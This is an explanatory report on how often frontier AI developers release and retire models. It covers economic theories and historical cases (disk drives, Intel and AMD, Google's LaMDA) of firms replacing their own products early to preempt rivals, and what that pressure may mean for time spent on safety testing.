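# Do AI developers replace their own models early to stay ahead of rivals? Release timing, model retirement and time for safety review

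## How AI models are released and replaced, and whether the pace is rising

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Most are large language models, which generate text and computer code. The few companies that build them are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others in China. These companies, or labs, sell access through chat products such as ChatGPT and through an application programming interface (API), which other firms pay by volume to use so that their software can send requests to a model.

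The labs now replace their best models within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By April 2026 it had released five more numbered versions, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Customers who move to a new model mostly stop paying for the old one, so some of the revenue from each launch replaces revenue the developer already had. Economists call it self-cannibalization when a firm's new product takes sales from its older one.

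Suppose a bakery sells 100 plain loaves a day, then adds a seeded loaf with the same profit per loaf. It sells 60 seeded loaves a day, 45 to people who used to buy its plain loaf and 15 to people who used to shop at a rival bakery. The 45 sales are self-cannibalization, because they replace sales the bakery already had. The other 15 are business stealing, which means a new product takes profit from rival firms, and they account for the bakery's whole gain. Without a rival, the bakery would have little reason to add the seeded loaf. But if the rival is about to introduce its own seeded loaf, many of the 45 customers will leave anyway, so the bakery may do better by introducing its loaf first, which is called preemption.

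AI developers may be replacing their own models for this second reason, or they may be finishing new models sooner or reacting to launches that have already happened. The difference matters for safety because testers look for dangerous abilities in the weeks between the end of training and release, and a developer that fears a rival will release first has a reason to shorten those weeks.

### From training to retirement

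A model version is one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output), with its own release date, name and price. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or a person scores the attempts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work around a training run. Researchers design improvements, write tests to measure them, catch bugs and unsafe behavior, and merge successful ideas into the main run.

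A developer's staff often use a new model before anyone outside the company does, a stage known as internal deployment. *Welcome to May 14, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had begun testing GPT-5.6 internally and would launch it in June. According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), the model launched on July 9, at least eight weeks after internal testing reportedly began.

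Testing overlaps with internal use. Outside testers get the model for a limited time, the evaluation window, while the developer does its own safety review to decide whether the model can be released and with what safeguards. The developer publishes the results in a system card. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to selected users first and to the public later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that seven described their release stages. Google says it tests a model internally, then gives it to trusted testers outside the company, and then opens it to a small portion of users.

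After release, a developer usually makes the new version the default in its chat product. API customers can stay on an older version by naming it in their requests, but the weights behind an API name can change. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its API names without changing the name.

Developers deprecate a model when they announce that they will withdraw it, and retire it when they stop serving it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) compiles both dates from the developers' own pages. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, gave notice on April 14, the day it released GPT-4.1, and shut the preview down on July 14, 137 days after its release. The first version of GPT-4 stayed in service for three years. One reason to retire models is the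 cost of keeping them available, which grows with the number a developer serves.

*When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put a model's typical lifetime at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. That looks too short for flagship models, because the retirement dates developers set for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fall about sixteen months after release. Researchers also have to choose which date counts as the end of a version's life. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which examines the sales that models lose to newer ones, uses the date when a version's last snapshot is retired.

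### What the release counts measure

Release cadence is how often a developer, or the whole industry, releases new model versions. Counts covering 2023 to 2026 all show that it has risen, but their figures for any one year differ by a factor of two or more. The investment firm ARK Invest gives the median gap between releases across five US labs, using data from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) averages the gaps between 67 flagship releases from seven labs, two of them Chinese. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which an AI search tool generated from a public release tracker, covers ten labs and a much wider range of models.

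| Days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK Invest, five US labs (median) | 37.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 11 (early 2026) |
| Segreto, seven labs (average) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (first half) |
| Keenable, ten labs (average) | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | about 3.9 (to July) |

ARK's gap widened in 2025 while the other two shrank, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of labs and on whether one uses a median or an average. Looser definitions of a release give much higher counts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists 338 frontier and major open-weight releases (open-weight means anyone can download the model's weights) between January 2025 and October 2026, or one every two days. LifeArchitect.ai (2026) counted a "major" model every 22 hours in April 2026. For 2024, Segreto counts 12 releases, *Prompt Migration* (2025) counts 15 to 18 and Keenable counts 55.

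Some of the industry-wide speed-up comes from more labs releasing models. If three labs each release a model every 60 days, the industry averages one every 20 days. If three more labs enter at the same pace, the average gap falls to 10 days, though no lab has sped up. In general, labs with gaps of g₁, g₂, … days have a combined gap of 1 ÷ (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …), which shrinks with every entrant. Artificial Analysis' *2025 Year End State of AI Highlights Report* describes a growing list of companies releasing models that year. Segreto therefore calls the fall in the industry-wide gap largely a composition effect.

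Segreto's figures suggest that changes in which labs are counted explain only part of the increase in releases. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Together, the two went from fewer than 7 releases a year to about 23, while all seven labs went from about 13 to about 46. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from Anthropic and OpenAI releasing models more often. The rest came from the other five labs, which either began releasing models or sped up.

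In June 2026, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that releases were speeding up only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Counting just major versions, it found that Anthropic had made six releases in the previous four quarters, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled. DeepSeek kept a steady pace, and Google stayed nearly flat through 2025 before a burst of releases in the second quarter of 2026.

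The finding about the other labs had weaker support and is now dated. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both wrote that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's data include Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, which scored close to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google has kept up its faster pace. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote at the top of its test of Gemini 4 Neon that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

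Whether minor variants are counted can change a single lab's average gap between releases fourfold. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 (February 5), the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 (February 17), Opus 4.7 (April 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (June 9) and Sonnet 5 (June 30). The average gap is 29 days for all six, which matches Segreto's figure, and 41 days without the Sonnet models. PulseAugur's *AI Model Releases Accelerate, Driven by OpenAI and Anthropic* summarizes Mollick's timeline, which includes only models that gain at least three points on a capability index. A three-point rule on Epoch AI's index would leave only Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 among the top-tier models, 124 days apart.

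Model names are a poor guide to how many new models have been released. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which a tracker can count as one release or three. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards and access rules. *Visual reference for frontier large language models*, a chart on the forum LessWrong, separates new models from updates mainly by how developers describe and market them. Under that rule, a developer can increase its count of new models by renaming its updates.

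### How long a model stays on top

A capability ranking avoids some of these problems, because a variant that improves nothing never takes first place. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measured how long each top model held the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 14, 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the average at 41 days in *The AI Colander* (2026).

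The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for why later models have led for less time, that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead at launch and that competition has become fiercer since. Even excluding GPT-4, turnover sped up, though far less than a comparison with GPT-4 suggests. The three longest leads after GPT-4's all began in 2024 and lasted 84 to 98 days, whereas no lead that began in 2025 or early 2026 had lasted more than 61 days by June 2026. Turnover may since have stopped speeding up. In Keenable's report, which uses a different index, the average gap over the last five changes of leader fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

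Three of the six longest leads on Epoch AI's index ended when OpenAI overtook one of its own models: o1 passed o1-mini, GPT-5 passed o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5. In each case, a developer that wanted to protect its existing models would have had a reason to wait. But the index measures ability, not sales or motives. GPT-5 Pro scored less than half a point above GPT-5, which stayed on sale beside it. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would be longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

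The small margins also explain how releases can become more frequent without faster progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen at a constant 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. If developers release more models a year while the top score rises at the same rate, the average gain per release shrinks. At that rate, a seven-week lead is worth about two points, while the uncertainty range around GPT-5.5 Pro's score spans almost twelve.

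AI progress sped up around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. More frequent releases can "mechanically" look like faster progress, so one of its tests interpolated between releases, and the conclusions held. However, the best fit was a jump followed by a steeper straight line, and a faster but constant rate of progress does not explain why the gaps between releases kept shrinking in 2025 and 2026. Other evidence points to further acceleration. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites data from the evaluator METR in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, down from every seven.

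### Why the pace might be rising

Every developer has a reason to release quickly, whatever its rivals are doing. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), argued in June 2026 that labs recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball was objecting to government limits on releases, but the same reasoning applies to a week of safety testing. A quick release is therefore weak evidence that a developer was trying to preempt a rival. Cost recovery and preemption would, however, lead to different release dates.

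| Explanation | Release dates it predicts |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Shortly before a rival's expected launch and ahead of the developer's own plan, even though its current model still sells well |
| Answering a rival | Days or weeks after a rival's launch, often ahead of plan |
| AI-assisted development | Gaps that shrink from one generation to the next at labs with the best internal tools, whatever rivals do |
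| Several versions from one base model | Runs of small upgrades close together, with a longer wait for each new base |
| Cheaper serving | Whenever a more efficient model or new hardware is ready, with lower costs and little gain in ability |
| Fundraising | Just before a funding round or share sale, with no link to rivals' launches |

In AI-assisted development, a lab uses its current models to build the next ones. For example, Anthropic's engineers use the coding tool Claude Code to write training and testing software for the next Claude, according to SwiftAlerts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents evidence from inside the company and, in a passage reproduced on the link blog skybrian, concludes that AI already makes Anthropic "move much faster". The Next Web reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude matched human researchers' judgment about the next step at difficult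 points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labor. This figure measures effort, although Kahn (2026) reported it as research output in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The number of experiments per active researcher had reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the work agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

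OpenAI's average gap between releases halved between 2024 and 2025, before its researchers used coding agents heavily. At the start of 2026 the median researcher there used them only modestly, and before June agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. AI assistance may well account for some of the shortening in 2026, but the earlier halving must have had another cause.

Reusing a base model is a more plausible explanation for the shorter gaps between releases in 2025. A passage on Willison's weblog attributes most of that year's progress to longer reinforcement learning on models of roughly the same size. A lab working that way can release an improved version without first training a larger base model. Segreto adds that labs began shipping improvements as point releases instead of saving them for an annual flagship, and that a lab can make this switch only once. If the switch is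 the main cause, the gaps should stop halving unless something else shortens them.

Some new models are cheaper to run than the ones they replace. Gemini 4 Neon scored only slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon in Artificial Analysis's tests but cost about 17% less per task, which is a reason to replace a model even without competition. There is less evidence that fundraising affects release timing. The Transparency Index notes that some developers publish roadmaps of upcoming models while seeking investment for larger training runs, but a roadmap does not show that investors influenced a release date.

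Many AI models now launch close to a rival's by chance alone. On Segreto's figures for 2026, OpenAI released a model every 35 days and the other six labs together released one about every 10 days. If the dates were random, the probability of at least one rival launch in the week before a given OpenAI launch would be 1 − e^(−7/10), or about one half, and for the day before it would be about one in ten. In 2023, when flagship releases were 38 days apart, the one-week probability was below one in five. A launch five days after a rival's was therefore stronger evidence in 2023 than it is now that one caused the other.

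Even when two launches are connected, it may be unclear which developer reacted to the other. If one lab releases a model on Monday and another on Tuesday, the first may have preempted the second, or the second may have responded to the first. The most useful evidence is what each lab had planned. A lab was preempting its rival if it moved its release date forward because it expected the rival's launch, and responding if it changed the date after that launch.

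## When a firm gains by replacing its own product: theory, disk drives and processors

Whether a developer would launch a model early to stay ahead of a rival depends on what the launch is worth to it. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn by investing in research and development (R&D) minus the profit it would earn without investing. For a firm that already sells a successful product, the profit without investing is harder to estimate because it depends on what rivals will do.

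### What a better product is worth

Suppose one firm, the incumbent, earns 10 a year from the only product in its market, and a better product becomes possible. If the incumbent alone sells the new product, it earns 14 a year. If another firm, the entrant, sells it instead, the entrant earns 8 and the incumbent earns 3 from the old product.

If there is no entrant, the new product adds only 4 a year to the incumbent's profit, because 10 of the 14 it earns replaces profit the incumbent already had. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this replacement effect in 1962. An entrant would gain 8 a year from the same product, since it has no earlier profit to lose. If launching cost the equivalent of 6 a year, an entrant would launch and an incumbent without rivals would not.

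Now suppose the entrant is certain to launch if the incumbent does not. The incumbent can no longer keep its 10. It gets 14 if it launches and 3 if the entrant does, so the new product is worth 11 to it, more than the 8 it is worth to the entrant. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly" (1982). If the two firms bid for a patent on the new product, the entrant would pay up to 8 a year and the incumbent could outbid it.

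The general condition compares three profits. Let M be the incumbent's profit if it alone has the new product, I its profit if the entrant has it, and E the entrant's profit in that case. The incumbent outbids the entrant if M − I > E, or equivalently if

M > I + E.

In the example, 14 is greater than 3 + 8. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, treat this as the normal case, because a monopolist earns more than two competing firms earn together. The condition does not include the incumbent's original profit of 10, because a firm that is sure to lose that profit has no reason to wait in order to protect it.

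Most firms are less certain about their rivals. If the entrant will launch with probability p, an incumbent that does nothing can expect to earn 3p + 10(1 − p). The new product is then worth

14 − [3p + 10(1 − p)] = 4 + 7p.

With a launch cost of 6, the incumbent should launch once p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A firm can therefore have good reason to replace its own product even if it thinks a rival's launch is unlikely.

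The argument also depends on the incumbent being able to keep the entrant out. Gilbert and Newbery wrote about patents, which give the owner that power. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) summarize their result, a monopolist will buy a patent whenever it costs less than the profit saved by preventing entry, even if the monopolist then neither uses nor licenses it. Such preemption can keep a new product off the market.

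Without a patent, both firms may sell the new product. Suppose the incumbent would then earn 6 and the entrant 5. If the entrant is going to launch anyway, the incumbent gains only 3 by launching too (6 instead of 3), compared with 11 if it could keep the entrant out. An early launch may still deter the entrant, because it lowers the entrant's expected profit from 8 to 5. An entrant with a launch cost between 5 and 8 would then stay out, while one with a lower cost would still enter.

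Firms can also trade the new technology. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery's argument assumes nobody can resell a patent. If resale is possible, an entrant that can develop the technology more cheaply always wins the patent race. In Gans and Stern's model, a successful entrant either licenses its innovation or sells itself to the incumbent, because the two firms have more profit to share if they do not compete.

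### Uncertainty about who will innovate first

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the outcome of R&D is certain. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in such models an arbitrarily small lead is enough to preempt a rival. Jennifer Reinganum replied in "Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly" (1983) that uncertainty can reverse the result. The economics blogger yyasuda (2011) explains that an entrant may invest in R&D and still fail. An incumbent that succeeds when the entrant fails has only replaced one monopoly product with another, so it has less reason to invest.

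The formula 4 + 7p shows the same reversal. If p is the probability that the entrant's R&D succeeds, the new product is worth more to the entrant than to the incumbent when 4 + 7p is below 8, that is, when p is below 4/7 (about 57%). The entrant would then be willing to spend more on R&D and would be more likely to develop the product first.

The reversal is larger when the new product would make the old one worthless. The winner then earns 14 and the loser nothing, so if R&D is certain to succeed, both firms would pay up to 14. If the entrant has only an even chance of success, an incumbent that does nothing can expect to earn 5, half of its current 10. The new product is then worth 9 to the incumbent (14 minus 5) and still 14 to the entrant.

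Reinganum later extended the analysis to a sequence of innovations, in which each winner earns monopoly profits only until a better product arrives. She found that a more inventive challenger soon replaces each leader. Frontier AI only partly fits this pattern, since OpenAI has surpassed its own leading model several times.

### How early a firm should replace itself

Nault and Vandenbosch (1996), in *Eating Your Own Lunch*, asked when a market leader should launch its next product. Their title comes from a saying among managers of high-technology companies that a firm should eat its own lunch before someone else does. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant each choose a launch date, and the incumbent weighs the profits from its current product against its lead in the next generation.

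We can adapt the earlier example to show how the race works. Suppose the new product will be useful only for the next five years, and launching it costs less the longer a firm waits. Yearly profits are the same as before, and whichever firm launches first keeps the other out. Each gain in the table is the extra profit until the end of the fifth year, minus the launch cost.

| Launch date | Launch cost | Entrant's gain from launching first | Incumbent's gain if it has no rival | Incumbent's gain if the entrant would otherwise launch then |
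|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | −10 | −30 | 5 |
| After 1 year | 36 | −4 | −20 | 8 |
| After 2 years | 23 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| After 3 years | 13 | 3 | −5 | 9 |
| After 4 years | 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

Without a rival, the incumbent would wait four years. The entrant would also prefer to launch after four years, when it would gain 5. But if it expects the incumbent to launch then, it does better to launch after three years. If it expects the incumbent to launch after three, it does better to launch after two. It will not launch after one year, because it would lose 4. The incumbent therefore has to launch just before the end of the second year to stay ahead.

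That launch costs the incumbent 23 and adds 4 a year for three years, or 12 in total, so the incumbent ends up 11 worse off than if it had kept the old product unchallenged. But if it waited and the entrant launched first, its profit would fall from 10 to 3 a year for those three years, a loss of 21. Launching first therefore leaves it 10 better off than waiting. In Nault and Vandenbosch's general model, too, the incumbent launches first unless the entrant can launch more cheaply, even if the incumbent loses money on the new product at the margin.

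They also found that the size of the launch cost does not affect whether the incumbent loses money. In the example, the entrant is ready to launch as soon as its profit of 8 a year would cover the cost, and the incumbent has to launch at about that time. The incumbent gains only 4 a year over its old product, so it cannot recover the same cost, whether large or small.

The 1996 model does not explain why entrants often launch first in practice. Nault and Vandenbosch (2000), in *Disruptive Technologies*, cite research showing that entrants account for a disproportionate share of product innovation in growing markets. Their revised model has two possible new products, one that extends the current technology and one that departs from it and earns more. An entrant can beat the incumbent if it has lower launch costs for the more profitable product. In their example, AT&T led in wired telephones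 and was developing cellular technology, but Motorola had a moderate advantage in wireless and overtook it in mobile phones.

The 2000 paper also defines a firm's incentive to preempt as its profits if it launches minus its profits if a competitor launches first. Intel, which then had 80% of the PC processor market, had the most to lose. In a market with several firms of similar size, an entrant takes some sales from each of them, so the leader has less of an advantage over the others.

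Pisano (2018) argues that replacing its own product works for a firm in some circumstances but not all. The firm can instead improve the old product and keep the customers who still value it. This may earn good profits for another ten years, which can be worth more than a new business in which the firm has little chance of succeeding.

### Customers, organization and the innovator's dilemma

Arrow's incumbent understands the new product and decides it is not worth the lost profit. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, offered a different explanation for why well-run firms fall behind, based largely on the disk drive industry. As Danneels summarizes it, a disruptive technology at first performs worse on the measures most customers care about, but better on another that matters to a small group. It then improves until it also satisfies the main market. Incumbents that spent their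 R&D budgets improving the existing technology struggle to catch up.

In Christensen's account, managers go wrong by doing what their best customers ask for. Those customers do not yet want the new product, so a project to build it has trouble getting money and staff when it competes with projects that serve them. If a new product appeals only to new customers, Arrow's effect would be weak, because the product would take few sales from the old one, but Christensen's would be strong, because none of the firm's current customers are asking for it. The question of which effect applies also arises with Google's hesitation to release a chatbot before ChatGPT came out.

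*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, notes that few academic theories have influenced business as much as disruptive innovation, but criticizes how rarely researchers have tested it.

For "Organizing for Radical Product Innovation" (1998), Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis surveyed firms in three high-technology industries about their willingness to cannibalize, meaning their readiness to reduce the value of their own existing investments for the sake of a new product. This willingness predicted radical innovation better than firm size did. But such a survey cannot easily separate cause from effect, since managers who have just launched a radical product are likely to describe their firm as willing. It also cannot show whether the willing firms expected a rival to launch first.

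A firm that has replaced its own product once may hesitate the next time. The American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) gives the example of Toyota, which released the first mass-produced hybrid car, the Prius, in 1997. After Tesla committed to fully electric cars in 2006, Toyota had to choose whether to make hybrids, electric cars or both, and it stayed with hybrids.

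### Hard disk drives, 1981 to 1998

In most industries, several of these forces act at once, so a firm's launch date alone does not show which one mattered. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, separated three of them for makers of hard disk drives: cannibalization, preemption and the cost of adopting the new product. He studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, which competed directly for use in desktop computers.

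Igami's 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* uses data from *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual trade publication that recorded the world's drive makers along with prices and shipments. Across four changes of disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did so adopted it about two years later than entrants.

Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, which determines how many old drives a new drive displaces. He then inferred production costs and calculated what each type of firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Finally, he built a model in which firms look ahead and decide each year whether to enter, adopt the new size, carry on or quit. He chose the launch costs that made the model's predictions best match what firms did.

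In the draft, adopting the new size cost incumbents less than half of what it cost entrants to enter with it (1.99 against 4.60). Higher costs therefore do not explain the incumbents' delay, although Igami notes that his estimate is a net figure and that incumbents may still have had some organizational inertia. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey by Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), reports that the published estimates of launch costs range from $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion, about a year's R&D budget for a specialist such as Seagate.

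To measure each force, Igami removed it from the model and simulated the industry again. To remove cannibalization, he split every incumbent into two independent firms, one that made old drives and one that could launch new drives without counting lost sales of the old ones. To remove preemption, he had incumbents decide as if their launches would not affect what other firms did. The draft measures the gap between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drives, averaged over several years.

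| Simulation | Adoption gap in the 2013 draft | Result in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| All three forces present | 10.32 points | Baseline |
| No cannibalization | 5.27 points | Gap shrinks by 57% |
| No preemption | 16.45 points | 38% fewer incumbents adopt in the long run |
| Equal launch costs | 51.73 points | |

The published paper estimates that cannibalization explains at least 57% of the gap, and that is the figure to use. The draft states at least 51%, but its own figures give 49%, because the gap falls from 10.32 to 5.27 points and 51% is the part that remains. Preemption and lower costs do not account for the other 43%. Both pushed incumbents to adopt sooner, so the gap would have been wider without them.

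The direction of both results makes sense, but the exact percentages depend on how the simulations remove cannibalization and preemption. Splitting each incumbent in two removes cannibalization but also adds firms to the market, which changes the level of competition. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that preemption is especially hard to remove, because doing so makes firms in the simulation act on false beliefs about their rivals.

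Preemption was strongest just before the market began to grow rapidly. In the draft, the estimated chance that an incumbent would adopt the new size in a given year rose to 37% as 1988 approached, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and joining them was no longer profitable. An incumbent that had missed the best time to launch was often better off giving up than following.

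Overall, the wish to avoid cannibalization outweighed the wish to preempt rivals in this industry, perhaps partly because there were so many competitors. In Gilbert and Newbery's argument, one incumbent can shut out one entrant. At the peak, seven incumbents and ten entrants were making the new drives, so no firm could have kept the market to itself by launching early.

### Intel and AMD, 1993 to 2004

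Intel is a common example of a firm that stays ahead by replacing its own products. Nault and Vandenbosch cite its 486, Pentium and P6 processors, each of which took sales from the one before and strengthened Intel's lead. But Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated that Intel would have improved its processors slightly faster if AMD had not existed, which seems to count against the idea that Intel was preempting AMD.

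They used quarterly data on prices, production costs, sales and processor speeds from 1993 to 2004, when the two firms sold 95% of PC processors. Both firms released new products nearly every quarter, and performance doubled about every seven quarters. In their model, each firm sets a price and an R&D budget every quarter, and more R&D raises the chance of a faster processor. Consumers decide whether to buy now or wait, considering the processor they own and the improvements they expect.

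With AMD removed from the model, the speed of the best processor improved 4.2% faster, at a rate of 62.4% instead of 59.9%. Intel's R&D spending more than doubled, according to Aguirregabiria and colleagues. Consumers were still worse off by about $12 billion a year because prices rose, by 50% according to Goettler and Gordon and by 70% according to the survey.

The explanation is that processors are durable, and 82% of the PCs bought in 2004 replaced older ones. *A Dynamic Structural Analysis of the PC Microprocessor Industry* (Gordon, 2007) describes the resulting trade-off for a seller, which is that each unit sold today reduces later sales. Even without AMD, Intel would have had to compete with its own processors already in people's computers. To sell another one, it had to offer something clearly better. A monopolist can also charge more for each upgrade, which makes R&D more profitable.

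The result depends on how many buyers already own the product. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, upgrades would have mattered less and a monopoly would have innovated more slowly than the two firms together. Competition also did more for innovation when consumers cared a lot about quality and little about price. When Goettler and Gordon ignored durability and its effect on demand, competition sped up innovation instead of slowing it.

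To keep the calculations manageable, their model allows each firm only one product at a time. It therefore includes competition between a new processor and the ones people already own, but not between a new processor and an older one still on sale. Unlike Igami's study, it cannot be used to estimate how much profit Intel gave up by launching a product that took sales from the rest of its range.

Still, the Intel case suggests that a firm may have the same reason to keep making its own products obsolete with or without a rival, so this behavior is weaker evidence that the firm is trying to stay ahead of one. Aguirregabiria and colleagues also warn against applying results from one industry to another, since the results depend heavily on the details. They describe a study of car makers in which adding another firm slowed innovation, but that study relied on a much simplified model of what car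 buyers want.

### What carries over to AI models

Intel's reason to compete with its own past sales mostly disappears when customers rent the product. Someone who bought a processor paid Intel nothing more until the next upgrade, on average 3.3 years later, whereas chatbot subscribers and API customers keep paying whether or not the developer releases anything new. A developer without rivals would still gain from a better model that attracted new customers or more use, but it could also keep collecting money from the old one, so Arrow's replacement effect would give it a reason to wait.

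Rivals should therefore affect the pace of releases more in AI than they did in processors. Goettler and Gordon's results support this, since competition sped up innovation in their model when they left out durability.

Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it without paying the developer, much as a PC owner can keep using an old processor. To sell access to its next model, the developer has to offer something better than its earlier release. Developers of closed models can retire an old version and leave its users to choose between the new version and a rival's, which Intel could not do with processors it had already sold.

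Renting also makes it easier to switch. An API customer whose software works with several models may need to change little more than a model name. Intel's customers were much slower to leave. AMD's share never rose above 22% in the period when it had the faster processor, and Goettler and Gordon's estimates imply that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel processor than for an equally fast one from AMD. An AI developer without such loyal customers can lose sales soon after a rival releases a better model. In the example, the incumbent's profit after the entrant's launch might be 1 instead of 3, which would make the new product worth 13 to an incumbent that could keep the entrant out.

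But AI developers generally cannot keep each other out, and customers who switch easily can also switch back. Suppose a developer launches seven weeks before a rival, about the median lead on Epoch AI's index. If the rival launches anyway, the early developer earns 14 a year instead of 10 for those seven weeks, a gain of 4 × 7/52, or about 0.5. Keeping the rival out for a whole year would be worth 11. A short head start is worth much more if customers build the new model into their products and stay, so whether preemption is profitable depends heavily on how quickly customers leave.

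When a market has several strong developers, a new model also takes fewer of its sales from its own developer's older models. Igami's demand model implies that a new product takes sales from existing ones in proportion to their market shares. If that held for AI, a developer with a fifth of the market would take only a fifth of its new model's sales from itself and the rest from rivals. It would then have good reason to release a better model even if it expected no rival launch. In practice, a developer's own customers are probably the most likely to try its new model, especially if it becomes the default in a chat product they already use, so the share taken from itself would be higher.

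The launch cost may be the most important part of Nault and Vandenbosch's model for safety. In the example, the incumbent launched two years earlier than it would have chosen without a rival and paid 23 instead of 3. To launch early, an AI developer may spend more on computing power and engineers' time, and give testers fewer days with the model. Much of the harm from a problem they miss may fall on people outside the company. In that case, the developer would consider only part of the added risk from a shorter evaluation when it chose a release date.

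## Google, OpenAI and the first chatbots, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Google closely resembled the incumbent in Arrow's replacement effect. Most of its revenue came from search advertising, and its researchers had a chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), that could answer some of the same questions as search without showing advertisements. Google did not release it widely. OpenAI, which had about 375 employees and no search business to protect, launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

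### Why Google held LaMDA back

LaMDA grew out of a side project by Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who wanted to build a program that could hold a convincing conversation, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Fox Business in March 2023. Google published a paper on his chatbot, then called Meena, in 2020. The team asked to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it.

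Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer (the design behind most language models), joined the project, and the team gave the model more data and computing power and named it LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference. De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to give outside researchers access and show the public a demonstration, but executives repeatedly refused, and both men left late that year to start their own chatbot company. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, says Google dropped the idea after his claims caused controversy within the company.

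Google publicly gave accuracy and reputation as its reasons for not releasing a rival to ChatGPT. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* relays an account of a December 2022 staff meeting where employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that LaMDA could give plausible but badly wrong answers, and that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk".

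There is good evidence that the accuracy problem was real. People who used tools based on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Google employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to make statements supporting Hitler. The safety objection is harder to separate from the worry about reputation, because the harms Google was worried about seem to have been mostly biased, offensive or false answers, which would also have embarrassed the company.

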